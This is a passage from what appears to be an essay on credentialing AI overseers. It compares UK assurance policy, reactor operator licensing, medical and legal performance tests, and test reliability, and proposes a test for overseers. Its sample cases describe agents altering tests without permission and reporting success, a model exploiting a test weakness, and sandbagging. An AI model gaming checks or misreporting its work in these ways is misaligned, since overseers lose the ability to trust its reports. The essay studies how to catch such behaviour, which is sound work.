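| The firm, through accreditation | Firms gain a recognised mark of quality | Few standards to judge firms against |

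The government chose certifying people as the most promising near-term route, but thought it premature to set up a regulated profession. It wrote that the quality of existing certificates is hard to determine, and that none are issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. It named IAPP's AI governance certificate among those that may teach some of the skills an auditor needs. Research with the Alan Turing Institute had found that assurance firms mostly train their own auditors, partly because the available courses have little practical use.

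Progress since then has been slow. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium under BCS, the British professional body for IT, with one year to write a voluntary code of ethics, draft a skills framework and map what information auditors need from their clients. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says the first certification will probably be in AI auditing. In July a new prime minister decided to abolish the ministry that had convened the consortium, according to The Stack's *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise* (2026). Penketh, in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, wrote that BCS was waiting to hear which department would take over the consortium. In September the deputy president of BCS, Emma Logan, still spoke of helping to build "some of the foundations" of an emerging profession, according to O'Sullivan's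 *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* (2026).

The order of work is better than IAPP's, since the skills framework is due before any exam. Collins would have been suspicious of the choice of BCS as leader, because BCS registers IT professionals and its own survey found wide support for registration. The Engineering Council's *Industry news* reports that 82% of respondents thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered, and 75% said they would trust one more if she were listed on a public register. The second figure is a reason for care, because people would extend the extra trust as soon as the register opened, whether or not anyone on it was good at the job.

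*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes checking firms instead of individuals. AISI would help set requirements for firms that assess AI systems in critical infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that meet them. An inspector could check a firm's old audit reports, the tools it uses and whether a second person reviews its findings, which an exam of individuals can't test. The government's objection that there are few standards to judge firms by still holds, and small firms might struggle with the cost. Clients would also still choose and pay the firms that assess their systems.

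### What a profession could add

Defenders of credentials have a good answer to sceptics, which depends less on the exam than on what a professional body can add to it.

Shared definitions would help oversight. Under New York's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, because it compares each group with the one that the tool selects most. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors had disagreed about which group to compare with. A short course and a multiple-choice exam could fix that. If all auditors calculated the ratio the same way, a regulator could at least compare their reports.

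A professional body can also bind its members to a code of ethics and expel those who break it. This gives an overseer some protection when a manager wants a quick approval, since she can reply that she would lose the credential if she signed. Logan similarly describes professionals as people who must sometimes challenge something even when it is awkward. ISACA has such a code and can discipline certificate holders. But expulsion matters only if employers require the credential, and that requirement excludes uncertified researchers. The body would also have to check samples of its members' reports, because it would receive few complaints if it waited for them. A rejected job applicant, for example, rarely learns that the audit used random numbers.

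A credential can also set a minimum standard. The head of the British Standards Institution argues in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* for a way to tell credible AI governance from "unchecked claims". Such claims are common, and the British roadmap cites a finding that 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A customer who knows nothing about AI cannot judge an auditor, so even a modest exam would protect her from the worst ones, much as licensing protected mothers from the worst midwives. This works only if she treats the credential as a minimum. If she stops asking about the auditor's past work, or accepts a certificate in place of the audit's evidence, she could end up worse protected than a customer who had never heard of the credential and asked to see everything.

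An organisation could test which of these happens. A large bank with 60 teams that review AI decisions might require a certified lead in 30 of them, chosen at random, and let the others staff the role as they liked. Over the next year it would plant the same faults in the AI decisions both groups review and count how many got past the whole team. It should let each team decide which other checks to keep, because having a certified lead might make a team relax, and the test should include that effect.

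## Testing people by having them do the work

An organisation that plants faults to compare its review teams could also use them to test candidates before giving them the job. This would be a performance test, in which a candidate does a sample of the work instead of choosing among answers. It addresses premise 4, because a candidate who has to find a fault in a log can't pass by recognising a description of one. American regulators have tried such tests on reactor operators, doctors and lawyers, with mixed results.

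### How the United States licenses reactor operators

Nobody may run the controls of an American commercial power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and candidates train for a long time before the exam. For the senior licence, which allows the holder to supervise other operators, Excelsior University's *How to obtain a Senior Reactor Operator License* (2022) lists 520 hours on shift under licensed operators, as well as classroom and simulator training. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, a class of twenty began preparing nearly two years before the 2011 exams, and ten of them took the exams, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort*.

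The written exam is multiple choice. According to NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, ordinary operators answer 75 questions and need 80% to pass. Senior operators answer another 25, and need 80% overall and 70% on those 25. NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* gives ordinary operators six hours and requires 38 to 45 of their questions to test comprehension or analysis instead of memory.

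Candidates also take a walk-through, in which they perform or simulate 15 tasks while an examiner watches and asks follow-up questions. Most tasks take place in the control room or simulator, and the rest in the plant. Candidates may consult the procedures and diagrams that operators normally use, though they must know certain emergency actions by heart. If a candidate asks the examiner to double-check a step, the examiner acknowledges the request but doesn't say whether the step is right.

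In the simulator test, up to three candidates run a simulated plant as a crew while things go wrong. They usually face two or three scenarios of 60 to 90 minutes each, and examiners grade each candidate individually. If a candidate starts to make a mistake and a colleague corrects it, the mistake still counts against her. The exam also tests more directly than most whether someone will object. If a candidate notices a colleague's mistake and lets it stand, the examiner may conclude that she agrees with it.

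Examiners have to decide in advance what counts as failure. NRC gives the example of an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. This is a poor standard, because a candidate who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet it. Under the current grading rules, NRC deducts three points for one critical mistake on the simulator and fails anyone who makes more than one, however well they do otherwise. Candidates must pass every part of the exam, so a high written score can't make up for failing the simulator test.

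An AIGP holder can renew by attending webinars, while a nuclear plant operator has to keep working shifts and taking tests. The operator's licence covers one plant and lasts six years, according to *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations. Operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duties. They also take an operating test every year and another written exam in each training cycle, which can last up to two years. In the standard programme they practise some events every year, such as losing coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as a failed instrument. At plants licensed under newer rules, the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires operators who fail the two-yearly exam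 to leave duty until they have retrained and passed a retake.

### Why this suits oversight, and where AI differs

A reactor operator watches a largely automated system that nearly always works, and she has to notice when it doesn't. Ordinary shifts reveal little about how she would handle a failure. A simulator can take her through a larger number of serious failures in an afternoon than she may meet in her career, and the yearly test checks that she still remembers what to do.

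AI oversight has the same need but lacks much of what makes the reactor exam possible. A reactor's controls change little from year to year and the plant has an approved simulator, whereas an AI system may change every few months and the field has no agreed simulator or list of failures to practise. Instruments usually help a reactor operator notice a fault, but the agent that altered the billing test reported success. Candidates in a reactor simulator also know that something is about to break. An oversight test therefore needs many cases in which nothing is wrong, so that candidates can't assume a fault.

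NRC recently faced a similar problem, because companies are designing new types of reactor that the standard exam doesn't fit. Its *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026) explains how these companies can write their own exams. A company first analyses the job, and experts may rate each task for frequency, difficulty, importance and risk. The company then matches each task to a suitable kind of test and records anything the tests don't cover. NRC considers written exams best for testing fundamental knowledge and its application, but says examiners can assess some skills only by watching people use them. It also wants a simulator to be as mentally demanding as the real plant. An oversight test with ten-line logs would not meet that requirement.

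An AI company could follow these steps for its own systems without waiting for the field to agree on a standard. But it shouldn't assume that reactor exams have settled premise 6, whether scores track performance on the job. NRC says the most accurate check would be to hire every applicant regardless of score and compare their scores with their later performance, but it rules this out as too dangerous. Nuclear companies may start with evidence that the exam matches the job and collect evidence about performance later, so a new plant could open with operators whose exam nobody has checked against their work. NRC also warns that correlations above 0.3 between tests and job performance are uncommon.

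AI oversight has an advantage for this kind of testing, because researchers can give copies of faulty logs to people who are likely to miss the faults, and nobody is harmed if they do.

### Acted patients

Medical schools test clinical skills with a series of timed stations. At each one, an actor plays a patient from a script. The candidate questions and examines the patient, and often writes notes afterwards. Every candidate sees the same patients, so examiners can compare candidates fairly. The actor can also hold back a symptom until the candidate asks about it, which isn't possible with a printed case.

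Until 2020, candidates for an American medical licence had to take an exam of this kind, Step 2 Clinical Skills. *The End of the USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam* (Stanley, 2021) describes a Turkish graduate who travelled to Philadelphia and saw 12 actors playing patients. The exam's sponsors suspended it in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and hoped to bring back an "appreciably better" version within 12 to 18 months. In January 2021, they announced that they had given up on bringing it back (USMLE, 2021).

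In a podcast from USMLE (2021), two people who had worked on the exam said it was canceled because of the pandemic, the fees, the need to travel to one of six cities, and doubts about its value, with no single factor deciding it. An online version would have brought unreliable connections, problems with supervision and unequal access. Osmosis, a company that sells medical study materials, adds in *USMLE® Step 2 CS and COMLEX-USA® Level 2-PE Canceled* that more than 90% of candidates passed, which had led people to question the exam's usefulness.

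A pass rate that high limits what anyone can learn from a pass. But the rate may have been high because the exam led medical schools to teach the skills it tested, which would be a benefit that the exam results couldn't show.

The sponsors didn't cite any finding that scores failed to reflect how doctors treat patients, so their decision is better evidence that performance tests are expensive than that they are inaccurate. Much of the cost came from bringing candidates and actors together. An oversight test could avoid most of that cost, since the logs and reports that overseers read are already on a computer.

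### Licensing lawyers by their work

Oregon now lets law graduates qualify through supervised practice instead of the bar exam. The Oregon State Bar requires 675 hours of work under an experienced lawyer, during which candidates collect eight pieces of written work and records of two client meetings and two negotiations. The state's bar examiners score all of these, so the supervisor doesn't decide who qualifies. Employers must pay candidates as they would other new graduates. Washington State Bar News' *New Pathways to Practice* (2026) describes a candidate with a new baby who chose this route because she couldn't afford to take months off to study for the bar exam again. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The First Attorneys Licensed Through Oregon’s SPPE Program* reports that the first group to qualify had five lawyers. There is hardly any record yet of how such lawyers perform.

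Washington's bar association sent a similar plan to the state's Supreme Court in April 2026. Candidates would complete 825 supervised hours, submit at least six pieces of written work and pass an open-book exam on state law, according to *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* in Washington State Bar News. Supervisors would use a standard form to assess how candidates handle two client interviews, a negotiation, factual research and their workload. The association hoped to start accepting applications in early 2027.

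Supervised practice covers things that a short test can't, such as whether someone keeps up careful work for months. But candidates work on different cases and have some choice over what to submit, which makes their portfolios hard to compare. In Oregon, a candidate whose work falls short can submit more until enough is accepted. Someone whose written work satisfies the examiners half the time would need to submit about 16 pieces to get eight accepted, and would then receive the same licence as anyone else. Corrections from a supervisor or a language model can also improve the work without making the candidate more competent.

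Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman (2024), in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, use data from more than four thousand Californian graduates and lawyers to argue for supervised practice. They say it covers more skills than a written exam and that candidates readily find supervisors. They acknowledge that their data can't show whether different assessors would reach the same decision, and that there are few, if any, independent measures of a lawyer's competence. Washington State Bar News cites a study of New Hampshire's practical route, whose students did better in standardised client interviews than lawyers admitted in the previous two years. That is encouraging, although those students may have been stronger to begin with.

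Supervised practice has another weakness as a test for AI oversight, because serious faults are rare. A trainee who spent all 675 hours reading agents' logs, at 20 minutes each, would read 2,025 logs. If one in a thousand contained a serious fault, she would see about two. Her supervisor would learn a good deal about her habits, but two faults are too few to estimate how often she misses them.

### One case says little about the next

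Doing well on one case in a performance test is weak evidence that someone will do well on the next. This weakness, which medical educators call case specificity, is easy to overlook because the tests look so much like the job. A doctor may handle a heart attack well and miss a thyroid problem an hour later. Similarly, an overseer who spots the altered billing test might not notice that an evaluation used prompts from the training data.

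Suppose that only a fifth of the variation in scores on a single case comes from lasting differences between candidates. The rest depends on whether this case happened to suit this person. One case then has a reliability of 0.2. Averaging over more cases leaves the lasting differences alone and shrinks the rest, since good and bad luck partly cancel. With 16 cases, the luck falls from 0.8 to 0.8 ÷ 16 = 0.05, and reliability rises to

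0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8

The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula. If one case has reliability r, then n similar cases together have reliability

R = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2, it gives:

| Number of cases | Reliability of the whole test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

The 0.2 figure is an assumption, and examiners would have to measure the actual value for oversight. If it were 0.3, about ten cases would be enough to reach 0.8. With either value, one impressive exercise at a job interview is a poor basis for choosing an overseer.

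The formula also explains why multiple choice is so hard to beat. At the pace of the AAIA exam, a candidate can answer 18 questions in the half-hour that one realistic case might take. Each question resembles the job less than the case does, but luck is far more likely to even out over 18 questions than in a single case.

### When practical tests predict poorly

Some evidence from law and medicine counts against the idea that performance tests work better than written exams. In Nevada, scores on the bar exam's practical tasks predicted lawyers' ratings no better than multiple-choice scores did, and mostly worse. Among American hospital doctors, scores on a written exam predicted patients' deaths, but supervisors' final ratings did not.

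The Nevada result could be partly due to the small number of tasks. If each practical task had a reliability of 0.2, the usual two tasks together would have a reliability of 0.33, and a true correlation of 0.40 with lawyers' effectiveness would shrink to about 0.23 (0.40 × √0.33) even if the ratings were perfect. British general practitioners saw 13 patients played by actors, which gives a reliability of 0.76 on the same assumption. Their clinical marks predicted sanctions better than their knowledge marks did. This fits the idea that practical tests work when they are long enough, but it could also be because patients complain about doctors who communicate badly, and seeing actors tests communication. The Nevada tasks may also have measured skills that the raters didn't notice or value.

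Supervisors' ratings are a different kind of evidence because they are general impressions, based on cases that weren't chosen to test the overseer and often formed without knowing the right answers. Counting what an overseer catches and misses in cases with known answers is therefore a better way to judge her work than asking her manager how good she seems.

This evidence gives reason to make a performance test for overseers long, score it against known faults, and compare it with a knowledge test before anyone relies on it. It doesn't prove that such a test would predict overseers' work better than the AIGP does.

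### A test built from three jobs

Judging evaluations, spotting misaligned behaviour and auditing deployed systems would each need their own set of cases. With 16 cases in a set, a test might take this long:

| Part | What the candidate does | Minutes per case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | Decides whether the evidence supports a release | 30 | 8 |
| Agents' logs | Accepts the work or identifies what should hold it up | 20 | 5⅓ |
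| Mock audit | Checks 16 of a company's controls against its records | 30 | 8 |

All three parts would take more than 21 hours, but most people need only the part that matches their job, which they could finish in a long working day. By comparison, an ordinary reactor operator may spend six hours on the written exam and four and a half on the simulator, plus time on the walk-through.

In one evaluation report, the team could claim 50 independent trials when it had run ten prompts five times each. Another could include a high score that the model achieved by exploiting a weakness in the test. Some of the sound reports should look worrying, such as one with several failures that the team counted properly and that don't matter for the planned use. In one log, an agent might change a test without permission, while in another, an agent might make the same change because its instructions mention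 a new price list.

In the mock audit, an actor could play the company's compliance manager, much as actors play patients in medical exams. The manager would describe an excellent review process but hand over only the records the candidate requests. Near the end, the manager could press her to sign because the company wants to launch the next day. This would give examiners some evidence of whether she objects under pressure, though she would know that this manager can't affect her career.

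If half of the cases in a test are faulty, a far higher share than at work, scores will probably overstate how many faults candidates would catch on the job. A lower share would be more realistic but would need a much longer test. Examiners should vary the number of faults between candidates and tell nobody what it is.

Candidates would pass if they caught at least five of the eight faults, gave a correct reason for each, and raised no more than two false alarms on the eight sound cases. Someone who flagged every case would fail for raising too many false alarms. Suppose able overseers catch 75% of such faults on average, weaker ones catch 40%, and both wrongly flag 10% of sound cases. If the cases are independent, about 85% of the able candidates and 17% of the weaker ones would pass. Some faults may be so serious that missing one should fail a candidate, just as a critical mistake can fail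 a candidate on the reactor simulator.

The team that runs the test would have to keep replacing cases, because online discussion would quickly spread the good ones. For comparison, the NRC doesn't allow examiners to repeat tasks or simulator scenarios on later days of an exam. New models also bring new kinds of fault and make old ones too easy. Since overseers use AI assistants at work, candidates should have one too. Before each round, the team could run that assistant on every case and drop most of the faults it finds by itself, because these would reveal little about the candidate. They should keep some cases in which the assistant raises a false alarm, since overseers also have to recognise those.

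Suppose examiners write 32 new cases a year, spending 20 hours on each at $100 an hour. That costs $64,000, or $128 per candidate if 500 people take the exam. If two markers each spend ten minutes on each of a candidate's 16 answers, at $60 an hour, marking adds $320 per candidate. The total of $448 is based on guesses and leaves out test centres, actors and administration, but it suggests a fee that isn't vastly higher than the AIGP's is now.

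The sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues ran in December 2025 also counted both misses and false alarms, but it compared detection methods, using one team, and awarded no credential. A test of individuals would need many more cases, and easier ones, because a case that nearly everyone gets wrong can't separate good candidates from poor ones.

### Combining the checks

A performance test doesn't have to replace the multiple-choice exam. Reactor operators take both, and an employer could use the cheap exam to decide who takes the expensive test. Take the earlier invented group of 1,000 candidates, of whom 600 are competent, and an exam that passes 85% of the competent people and 40% of the others. The performance test passes 85% and 17%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results are:

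| Checks | Competent who pass | Others who pass | Share of passes who are competent | Performance tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam only | 510 | 160 | 76% | 0 |
| Performance test only | 510 | 68 | 88% | 1,000 |
| Exam, then performance test | 434 | 27 | 94% | 670 |
| Exam with a lower pass mark, then performance test | 495 | 51 | 91% | 882 |

Giving the exam first avoids 330 performance tests but turns away 76 competent people who would have passed one. A lower pass mark, which lets through 97% of the competent candidates and 75% of the others, turns away only 15. I think the lower mark makes more sense when a good performance test follows, especially for someone like a machine-learning researcher who is excellent at finding faults but has never studied governance. The exam then only has to keep people who lack the basics from wasting a day on the performance test.

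The table probably overstates how well the two tests work together. People who are good at tests in general may pass both without being good overseers, and the two tests' errors would then overlap. A trial in which people take both tests could measure the overlap.

Supervised practice makes most sense after these tests, because it teaches an overseer about a particular system and its normal behaviour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses operators for a single plant for much the same reason. Real faults are rare, so the supervisor should introduce some deliberately.

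Planted faults would also help long after the training ends, and would give an employer better evidence about a particular person than any certificate does. Suppose an overseer reads 40 logs a week and her employer slips one faulty log among them, with a safeguard so that nobody acts on it. After 50 weeks, she has read 2,000 logs, including 50 with planted faults. If she catches about half of those, the standard error of her hit rate is about 7 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50)), compared with 18 points for the eight faults in the test. Faults would be much scarcer than in the test, though still more common than in ordinary work. She wouldn't know which logs were planted, and she could learn from each one she missed.

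Planted faults also have limits. They cover only what their writer thinks can go wrong, so an overseer could catch every one and still miss a new kind of misaligned behaviour. A company with one overseer may have nobody else who can write them. Colleagues may warn one another about the tests, and if an employer uses the results to punish people, they will soon flag everything. The results also depend on the tools and time the company provides, so they are a good check on its oversight as a whole but a less reliable guide for the overseer's next employer.

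Most importantly, planted faults come too late to help with hiring. An employer choosing between strangers needs evidence in advance, and a day of realistic cases would probably provide more than an exam alone, if somebody builds the test and checks that it works. Until then, an employer can ask each applicant to review a few of the employer's old logs, some sound and some faulty. A test of four cases would have a reliability of only about 0.5 on the earlier assumption, so the result should count as one piece of evidence among several.
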